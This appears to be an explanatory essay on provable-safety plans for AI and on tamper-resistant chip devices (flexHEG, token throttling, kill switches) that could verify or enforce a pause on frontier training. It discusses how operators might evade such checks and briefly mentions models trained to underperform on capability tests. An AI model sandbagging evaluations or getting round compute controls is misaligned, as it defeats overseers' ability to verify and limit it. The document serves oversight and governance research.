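# Hardware-enabled guarantees as the means of enforcing a pause in provable-safety plans for AI

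## Why would a plan for provably safe AI need an enforceable pause?

A provable-safety plan would allow a powerful AI system to run only with a mathematical proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that it meets a stated safety requirement. Regulators already require strict certification for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and the plans would extend that practice to AI. But nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system, and learning how may take longer than building the system. Some of the researchers behind the plans have also worked on ways to hold back unproven systems in the meantime. Their most developed idea is a tamper-resistant device, placed beside each AI chip, that checks what the chip is doing and can block forbidden uses.

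### What the guarantee consists of

The fullest statement of the goal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It defines guaranteed safe AI as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or a single output, against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

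One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. When someone submits a sequence, the verifier calculates an upper bound on its risk of harmful use, and the machine runs only if that bound falls below a conservative limit set in advance.

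How hard this is depends on the specification. If the specification is a fixed list of known pathogens, the job is close to ordinary software verification, and Dalrymple and colleagues count it among the easy early wins. If it must also cover unlisted sequences, perhaps including one an AI system has just invented, the verification depends entirely on the model of biology. We could not determine whether a molecule poisons people from a perfect model of physics alone, because that also depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

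A proof of this kind is therefore only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound on safety for a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

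They also grade verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make the system misbehave, is level 4. Much of today's safety testing is of this kind, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

### Why the proof may come late

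The record of formal verification gives some reason to expect a long wait for provably safe AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe as "gargantuan" the effort behind seL4, a small operating-system core that people wrote together with proofs of its properties. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees are very burdensome even for relatively simple properties of software. World models are further off still, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes them as "challenging to construct". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates provably safe AI as of medium feasibility and 3 to 15 years away. That range is a judgment listed in a table without a derivation, but it gives a rough sense of how long the wait could be.

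AI systems can now do much of this labour, especially writing code and finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro built their 2023 plan on the expectation that they would, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that AI coding agents could make proofs affordable for infrastructure components that were previously out of reach. The case for relying on AI is weaker for the other two parts, the world model and the specification. A theorem prover cannot check whether a model of human biology has left out a toxic pathway, and Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI assisting.

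A second difficulty with the reply is that AI also speeds up the rest of AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, the absolute speed of verification research matters less than its speed relative to the other research in the laboratory.

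Cost is another reason for an enforceable pause. The first developer to attempt a safety proof pays for all the groundwork, while a competitor who skips the proof avoids that expense and ships sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, plausibly, that guarantees get cheaper with use because a good specification and a scalable method of proof can be reused for other systems, but those savings come only after the groundwork is done.

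### What happens to a developer who waits alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out the problem for two countries, a leader in AI and a follower, each of which can pause its capability research or advance. In Gan's worked example, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control of AI at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both advance, and a lone advancer takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the resulting payoffs, the leader's comes first in each cell:

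| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The leader does better by advancing in both cases, and the follower faces the same payoffs, so both advance and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies.

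The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The ordering of the payoffs matters more than the numbers, and it could be different. If the catastrophe risk from a single advancing country were above 34% and the other inputs stayed the same, a country would no longer gain by cheating on a paused rival. Each side would then want to pause if it was sure the other would too. Governments that feared AI enough would need only that reassurance, while governments that feared it less would also need something to stop them, or their rival, from cheating.

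A leader that paused alone would keep its lead only until the follower caught up. The follower makes its own progress and also picks up knowledge from the frontier, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose the gap is G, the follower's own monthly progress is a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. This is longer than the follower's original lag because diffusion slows as the gap closes. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, a figure Gan took as an input from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, the time would fall to 4.4 months.

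A leader could slow down instead of stopping. In the same scenario, a leader that devotes just under 1% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, is never overtaken, and takes about 47 months to make the progress it would otherwise make in 18. This is the strongest argument for a leader acting alone, and it deserves more attention than it usually gets. But it assumes that the follower's research runs at about an eighth of the leader's full pace. The leader also still has a very powerful system after about four years, whether or not anyone has proved it safe, and four years is near the bottom of the 3-to-15-year range.

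### A delay of six weeks

In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company planned to use the time to improve security and alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

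Anthropic held back one training run for six weeks, but this delayed dangerous capabilities very little because its other research went on. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's modelled median estimate of a two to three day delay, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The two men also disagree about what should follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and asks for a slower pace instead. Lifland answers that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. A provable-safety plan faces the same problem unless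 its proofs arrive very fast. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that the United States could manage a short pause alone, since most frontier development happens there, but that a longer halt needs global enforcement.

### Why the proposals centre on chips

Ideas cross borders easily, and anyone with access to a finished AI model can copy it, because it is a file. The hardware used to train it is much harder to hide. Developers train large models on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI computation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP every second, or about two months on 20,000 such chips running at full capacity. Frontier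 training therefore requires large numbers of accelerators. Only a handful of companies can design competitive ones, and even fewer can manufacture them.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that, after nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, the next things to secure are the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and the supply chains behind those factories. Control of that sector, they argued, could limit the rate of progress in frontier AI. Their version of this control relies on provably compliant hardware, meaning chips that act only after checking that a formal specification is met.

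*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments hesitate to restrain their own industry without credible assurance that rival states will do the same. Dalrymple and Nora Ammann co-wrote both this paper and the guaranteed-safety paper. Existing methods of checking on each other would require so much access that secrets would leak, and there is no neutral inspector whom every major power trusts. The paper proposes a device on the chip to fill that role. The device would produce attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements about its own identity, configuration or activity. By combining the records of many chips, a developer could show that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the model itself.

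Such a device could verify whether a developer kept a rule, or enforce the rule by stopping the chip from breaking it. In the table's terms, verification would be enough for two countries that each want to pause if the other does. With Gan's payoffs, verification works only if the cheated side discovers the breach early enough to restart its own programme and spoil the cheater's gain. Enforcement aims to prevent cheating altogether.

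### Three kinds of pause

A cap on training size forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP. It is the simplest rule to write down and the closest to what a chip can measure. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time.

A halt to new frontier models forbids any model more capable than those that already exist. Petrie and colleagues imagine states temporarily guaranteeing such a halt to each other when the danger of losing control of AI looks acute. A state could guarantee that nobody has ever trained a model above some FLOP threshold on a given set of chips. It could also run a capability test during training that stops the training if the score gets too high, though they admit that detecting a model trained to do badly on the test is a very difficult open problem. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI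 Futures Project that Gan summarises, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. A provable-safety programme might make progress in a five-year pause like this.

A limit on AI-run AI research restricts the use of AI systems to build their successors, but doesn't restrict training. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a markedly stronger model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day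 wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are similar in size to Gould and Bostock's, but don't independently confirm them, because both used the AI Futures Project's model. All of these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

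This last kind of limit would suit a provable-safety programme in one respect, because Amodei's rule covers only work on the capabilities of future models. A company could therefore use its newest model to write specifications and search for proofs from the first day. But a device that only counts operations could not be used to distinguish that work from the same model designing its successor.

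## What do provable-safety advocates ask the hardware to do?

Provable-safety plans give the hardware three jobs. Chips can permanently refuse to run any code that lacks a proof of safety. They can hold back frontier training until such proofs exist. They can also supply evidence that lets rival states check on each other. Advocates often write about these jobs together, and one device might do all three, but the jobs have different requirements. For instance, a chip can count operations without any definition of safety, which is enough to enforce a pause but not to restrict chips to code that is proven safe.

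Provable-safety advocates write surprisingly little about using hardware to pause AI. Tegmark and Omohundro imply a pause but never ask for one. Later work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), the devices that Petrie and colleagues propose, treats a pause as one option among many. Some of the same people also want the hardware for reasons unrelated to slowing AI down.

### A gate that opens only for proofs

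Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. Such a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it is quick, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People would need to trust the checker and the specification, but would not have to trust or even understand the AI system that wrote the program.

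The rule that governs such hardware is a provable contract. It generalises the smart contract, a blockchain program that makes a payment only when certain conditions hold. Secure hardware checks a formal specification before a drone takes off or a GPU starts a job. The machine is supposed to be physically unable to violate the contract, whereas ordinary contracts work partly because people fear the courts. A provable meta-contract restricts how people may create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

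Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would put safeguards in many technologies, not only AI chips. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. Under the plan, the design software would not produce the virus, the data centre's GPUs would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA machine would not make the sequence and the drones would not fly.

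The proofs have to cover the hardware too because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. This work is far from finished. Apple's products already contain a protected area for storing keys and encrypting data, but Tegmark and Omohundro list a mathematical framework for provably compliant hardware as an open problem.

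Tegmark and Omohundro envisage a mandate on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. Whether their plan contains a pause depends on when the mandate takes effect, and they give no date. If it took effect today and demanded strong safety proofs, compliant chips would not run any general-purpose AI system until somebody produced a proof, which would amount to a pause. If the mandate waited for the proofs, it would not block any systems in the meantime. The later date fits their plan better, because they put the hardware standard last in their list of steps, after AI has discovered useful algorithms and turned them into proof-carrying code.

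A strict gate would also obstruct the first of those steps, in which Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover the algorithms. Training a neural network means running it many times without a proof. Either research clusters, where a developer would most want to cheat, would need an exemption, or training would need a weaker specification, such as a proof that nothing leaves the cluster except through the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want requirements to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves room for a weaker specification, but they do not work out what it would be.

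Provable-safety advocates see a timing problem. An AI system might have to be as generally capable as a person before it could write out everything it knows as ordinary code, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late. The advocates offer a technical solution, although a pause would be the obvious response. They suggest that a second AI system could examine the first one's neural network and extract the algorithms from it.

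Tegmark (2023) came closer to asking for a halt in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given that December. He said that general-purpose AI without quantitative safety bounds "should be illegal", just as it is illegal to sell a drug with no figures for its side effects. Such a ban would last until developers could provide those bounds. But drug companies can develop and test a drug before they have permission to sell it, so a similar AI law could restrict deployment while developers went on training larger models in private.

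### Brakes that need no proof about AI

At the end of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest some simpler uses for the hardware. Mortal AI has a built-in expiry date, which the hardware enforces with its own clock. Geofenced AI runs only in permitted places, and the hardware checks its location with a location module. Throttled AI runs on chips that need a "crypto drip", a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, to keep operating. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the throttling idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

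A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them across its chips. If the tokens expired after a short time, the regulator could stop issuing them to shut down every system that depended on them. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that they soon die if they escape from the laboratory.

Suppose, for illustration, that each token permits 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is an hour's work for a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP every second. A regulator could then cap a project's total computing at about 10²⁶ FLOP by giving it 28 million tokens. If each token expires an hour after the regulator issues it, the project cannot stockpile tokens, and the regulator can halt the project within an hour by issuing no more.

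The hardware has to check a clock, a location or a signature, all of which engineers can specify exactly. This doesn't require anyone to prove anything about an AI system's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore count hardware with a geofence, a time limit, a throttle or a kill switch among the "low-hanging fruit". They add that geofencing and remote kill switches may be feasible even if the most ambitious goals of guaranteed safe AI are not.

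This may be the most useful claim in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper for anyone who wants a pause. If it is right, the brake could be ready before the proofs are, or even if they never are. But they use the claim to show that partial successes would be worth having, and don't say that the brake should hold AI back while the proofs are being developed.

They also warn that simply switching a system off may be unsafe. A moving car needs its controller, for example, so a safety-critical system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Stopping training is less of a problem, because a developer can save a half-trained model and resume later. A kill switch is therefore better suited to pausing training than to shutting down AI systems that people already rely on.

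In one of their worked examples, an AI system allocates computing resources among a data centre's many customers. The specification requires it to do so efficiently under the customers' contracts, to obey the law, including any "compute caps", and to detect and resist break-ins. The world model describes the centre's cryptographically secured hardware and how the centre separates its customers and shares out its resources. A proof could then show that the system never lets a customer exceed the cap. The example does not specify the cap, which could be low enough to stop all frontier training or too high to stop anyone.

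Dalrymple and colleagues leave the decision to pause to the reader, although parts of their argument favour a pause. They want developers to bear the burden of proof above some threshold of risk or capability, which implies that a system without a proof should wait. They refer readers to other work on the politics, including Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing among AI developers. But they also think that guaranteed systems could stay competitive with others, and to the extent that this is true, a pause matters less.

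### Dalrymple's first design, and why he revised it

Whoever issues the tokens for throttled chips has a great deal of power over the chips' owners. Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG was meant to avoid this by having each chip apply rules that many states had agreed on and report to no one.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on Bengio's website, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure everyone that no credible effort could break them. Without that assurance, the main concern is still who will release the more powerful system first. The law usually punishes cheating afterwards, but an AI catastrophe could make later punishment pointless. The rules therefore need a technology that gives every major player high confidence that no player can break them alone.

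This argument covers safety mechanisms "of whatever kind", so it would apply to a rule that demands proofs as well as to a cap on training. The first use on the memo's list is a limit on the total FLOP of a training run. The memo therefore implies a way to slow or stop training, but it doesn't specify when to use it or for how long. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a longer report from the same month, that AI was "not yet powerful enough" to require strong international governance, though it might be in a few years. They wanted the hardware to be ready in case governments needed it, but were not calling for an immediate pause.

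The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple and Ammann worked, commissioned a fuller study, dated April 2025, which consists of an overview, a volume on technical options and a volume on international security. In an appendix to the overview, Petrie and colleagues describe the original vision and explain why they no longer think it is feasible, at least for early devices.

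Provable-safety advocates want each device to enforce a transparent set of rules automatically, with no software bugs and no possibility of physical tampering. The device would send nothing back to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit what future rules could contain, so that nobody could later use the devices for surveillance.

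Petrie and colleagues found several problems with this. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of frontier systems are probably too hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check them when someone is trying to cheat. If the chip cannot make these judgments alone, its owner has to share some information with an authority and no longer has perfect privacy.

The vision also depends on nearly flawless checking, updating and tamper protection, and no one could justify trusting a technology that much before it was widely used. Early devices would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a registry of the devices' owners and locations. Eight months earlier, the memo had raised the possibility of doing without registries, geolocation and human inspections.

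Limits on future rules are harder still. Someone would have to invent a formal language for rules, define notions such as "backdoor" and "phoning home" in it, and write a permanent layer of firmware with no errors in its first version. Even then, the people with the power to set the rules might decline to limit that power. States could also see binding international rules on their chips as a violation of sovereignty, and such a regime might be less stable than one built mainly on verification.

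Dalrymple co-wrote this assessment of his own idea, so it deserves more weight than a rival's criticism would. But the problems are more serious for the gate than for the brake. The gate needs a definition of safety that a chip can apply, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet write one for many of the properties that matter. The brake needs a count of operations, which is clearly defined but technically difficult to obtain across thousands of chips.

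The revised definition makes automatic enforcement optional. In one of the new configurations, the binding commitment, a chip owner voluntarily accepts a rule and cannot remove it for a set period, and other parties can verify this. This would suit a temporary pause well. For example, two states could each bind their own chips to a training cap for two years. Petrie and colleagues present a pause only as one possible use of the device, writing that states "may be interested in" a temporary halt.

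### How quickly a brake would have to work

Dalrymple's talk *flexHEG* (2025), published two months before the date on the ARIA study, kept more of the original vision. He wanted owners to be able to trust that the device would never spy on them, whatever updates it later received, and he wanted it to work in a data centre with no outgoing connection. He also wanted updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future rules, and the authorities to be able to change the rules about every ten minutes so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe.

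Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of an update interval, but they would make it adjustable. The length of the interval matters a lot for enforcing a pause, because a chip applies a new rule only after receiving it. With three months between updates, a developer with 20,000 chips could start and finish a two-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP before the chips had to accept a new cap. With ten minutes between updates, the same chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of the run, in each interval.

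In the same talk, Dalrymple described a cap on how many advanced AI agents could run at once, which would have no end date and so would not be a pause. Each agent would need a tradable token, like the medallion that licenses a taxi, and there might be only 50,000 tokens in the world. The cap would apply whether or not anyone had proved the agents safe.

He also suggested that, to make racing less attractive, chips could be designed not to run a model with certain capabilities until its developer had shared access with every party to an agreement. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone gets a payoff of 3.2, compared with 2.5 if both countries pause. If the hardware required that country to share control equally, and nothing else changed, it would get 1.6 and its rival 2.2. Each country would then do better to pause whatever the other did, so the two would no longer face a prisoner's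 dilemma.

This result depends on perfect sharing, which Dalrymple's version does not provide. The other parties could run the model on their own hardware, and nobody could take it away from them, but they could not train it further, so the country that built it would keep some of its advantage. Dalrymple lists all of this as what the hardware would make possible and leaves his audience to decide whether any of it should be used for a pause.

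### Evidence that a rival could believe

Dalrymple and colleagues expect safety proofs themselves to help rivals cooperate, since anyone can check a proof against a public specification without trusting the party that issued it. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which they think states could ratify largely because each could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

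The plan has a gap, because a certificate covers only the system that carries it and gives a rival no information about systems in other data centres. Nuclear inspectors have the same worry about undeclared material. However good its proofs are, a state needs evidence about its chips to show that it has no secret training run.

Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic and think networks of provable contracts could eliminate prisoner's dilemmas by making each participant bear the harms it imposes on others. This may be true once everyone has joined. But a contract binds only the hardware that runs it, and persuading a rival state to install that hardware is a large part of the original problem.

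*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the ARIA study, says that FlexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in international governance. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann et al.) says that sophisticated hardware mechanisms might prevent breaches of a multilateral agreement as well as detect them. Such an agreement could, for example, impose a pause, set rules for safety tests, or keep certain models out of weapons.

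### Advocates with other reasons

ARIA responded to faster AI progress, a common argument for a pause, by changing its research. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched, builds mathematical tools for guaranteeing the safety of AI systems. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its toolkit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity, and that Dalrymple is becoming a technical advisor.

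ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* bases part of its case on benefits to energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, which it estimates at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. But a national research funder is unlikely to call for an international pause, so this is weak evidence about what Dalrymple or Ammann would want governments to do.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, writing in a personal capacity, argue that chips that could verify how people use them would help AI spread. They argue that wide access to powerful AI invites misuse and theft, while tight restrictions stifle innovation and entrench the powerful, and that such chips would ease this trade-off.

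Ammann and Dalrymple compare today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant to buy because they could not tell how far a car had travelled. An AI developer similarly struggles to prove that a model passed a safety test without handing the model over. They propose a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry could develop further.

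The essay lists seven uses for the hardware, one of which is enforcing a compute threshold. The hardware could block training above the threshold, or allow it only with a licence. Another use is exports, since a country could sell AI chips widely if the safeguards stayed in place wherever the chips went. The essay proposes the threshold openly, and the rest of its argument would hold without it, so it is hard to read as a disguised pause proposal. Still, its aims overlap with those of a pause, because a later agreement could cover any chip sold with a working device inside.

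*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) supports flexHEG for a different reason. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer cannot control how people use it. The paper proposes building safety into the hardware, so that it does not depend on restricting who may have the model. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly argued in 2023 that a malicious user could not make even a freely available model break the rules of the hardware it ran on. Both arguments are based on the assumption that powerful models will circulate, which is close to the opposite of a pause.

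Export security is also the motive in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk by the US congressman Bill Foster. Foster describes legislation that would require high-end AI chips to be able to prove their location. It would also provide for a study of time-limited licences, but would not mandate them. Chip owners would have to renew these licences periodically with a body controlled by "the trusted democracies of the world". Foster thinks this will be necessary for chips in countries that the United States only partly trusts.

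The mechanism is almost the same as Aguirre's supply of tokens, except that one group of countries would control the supply. That could reassure an American official about a data centre abroad. But even if these chips spread around the world, they would give China no reason to believe in an American pause, because China would have no say over the licences and no independent way to check what American chips were doing.

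## How would a flexible guarantee device work?

A flexHEG device adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI accelerator. The guarantee processor checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules, and the enclosure keeps the owner from interfering with either chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second volume of the ARIA study, gives the fullest technical description. Most of the design has not yet been built, though one prototype monitors an accelerator's power use.

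Both parts follow from the two requirements in Dalrymple's original proposal, the August 2024 *flex HEGs memo*: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently wrecking the chip, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

### The processor and its casing

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with a secure clock, a source of random numbers and a private key for signing statements. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, which contains 192 copies of the same basic unit. The guarantee processor could then repeat a sample of the accelerator's arithmetic.

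Keeping this processor separate makes it easier for outsiders to inspect. Accelerator designs are trade secrets, but the guarantee processor's design could be open source. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random, scan them and compare them with the published design. A state that still suspected a backdoor could ask for each device to contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and to act only on an answer that at least two of them agreed on.

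The enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its walls might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it, with a battery to keep the sensors running when the power is off. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because inspectors only need to find out if an owner has tampered with many devices. Enforcement needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because otherwise an owner who didn't mind getting caught could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator.

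The device could respond by erasing its keys or by destroying the accelerator with a surge of voltage. The chip could also contain thousands of antifuses, tiny switches that close permanently and leave it unable to work. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The people who set the rules could therefore stop a chip from working but not destroy it.

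Heat complicates the design because a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Engineers could enclose one chip, a whole server or a rack. A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design around standard equipment, but the more chips it holds, the more often one will fail, and opening the enclosure for repairs weakens its security. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

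### One step of a training run

When a developer trains a model on several thousand accelerators, the developer's program runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) in each server. The CPU sends an accelerator a kernel, a short program for one mathematical step, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices). Petrie and Aarne favour a layout called an interlock, in which all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor.

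In the version they most want to develop, the developer's software declares each step as it happens, for example "multiply these two blocks of memory and put the result here". The guarantee processor compares the declaration with its own measurements. It can read the accelerator's memory, which holds the model, and inspect the kernels and the network traffic. It can also use the chip's built-in performance counters and measure its power use. Power is a crude measure, but an owner can't easily falsify it without altering the hardware. Using several measurements makes cheating harder because a cheat has to keep them all consistent.

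The guarantee processor can also check the answer by recomputing a random sample of its numbers. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP, or about a millisecond on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Recomputing one number in the result takes only about 16,000 FLOP, so the guarantee processor could check 100 numbers with less than two millionths of the original work. If 5% of the numbers were wrong, it would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. This confirms the declared work, but the chip might also be doing undeclared work, so the other measurements are still necessary.

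The guarantee processor then logs the step and signs a receipt, which goes with the result to the next accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the log every second. Their figure of 10 looks low, because an accelerator doing only the multiplication above would finish a thousand kernels a second, and the log would grow a hundred times faster. Either way, the devices would have to summarise as they went, for example by keeping a running total of FLOP.

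If the rules include a cap on training size, the guarantee processor checks whether the next step would take the run over the cap. A device configured to enforce the rules would block that step, stopping the run but leaving the chip undamaged and able to do other work. A device configured only for verification would let the step through, but the developer could no longer get a signed statement that the run had stayed under the cap.

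Logging every step this way still needs a lot of research, but there are easier options. The device could keep detailed records for human auditors, though these would reveal the developer's secrets to them. It could infer the type of work from patterns of power use and communication, but a developer could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. The hardware could also accept work only through a restricted programming library that left out forbidden operations. Petrie and Aarne also suggest having a language model read the logs locally. Developers of the checks could later replace it with a better model and run that on the old logs, so anyone who cheated would also risk being caught by future models.

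### Why the network card is a promising place

An interlock has to keep up with the data that passes through it, and the amount of data depends on where the interlock sits. Nvidia's H100 accelerator exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators over a fast connection called NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the outer connection. They guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it. Only the outer connection is comfortably within the 1–2% limit.

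That connection already runs through a network interface controller (NIC), which a server uses to exchange data with the rest of the data centre. Modern NICs handle up to 100 gigabytes a second, encrypt data as it passes and contain processors that engineers can reprogram. They can also read the accelerator's memory directly. Amazon's Nitro system uses NICs to keep its cloud customers separate from one another, and Amazon fits its own NICs to servers built around Nvidia's accelerators. So a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer could plausibly supply the device.

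But some traffic can bypass the NIC. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators over NVLink, and traffic between them need not pass through a NIC. This gap is tolerable for a pause on frontier training, because 72 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 44 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A more serious problem is that kernels usually reach the accelerator from a CPU in the same server, without passing through the NIC. A NIC could cut the server off from the network, but to control everything that enters, it would need an enclosure around the whole server, including the CPU.

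Data-centre operators would also have to cooperate. The largest ones have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly.

### How encryption confines work to a cluster

Large training runs need constant communication between accelerators. If the guarantee processors control the encryption keys, they can also control which accelerators work together.

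The developer submits a list of which devices will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the devices on its part of the list. The authority returns a signed approval and the receiving devices' public keys, which encrypt messages so that only those devices can read them. The guarantee processor then creates a random session key to encrypt its data, and sends each approved device a copy of the session key encrypted with that device's public key. Any other device that receives the data can't read it. In a decentralised version, each device looks up the public keys in a local table instead of asking for permission.

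An authority could use the version that requires permission to enforce a pause by approving only small clusters. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years on 1,000 of the chips in the example. The authority would not have to understand the developer's code or decide whether a model was dangerous.

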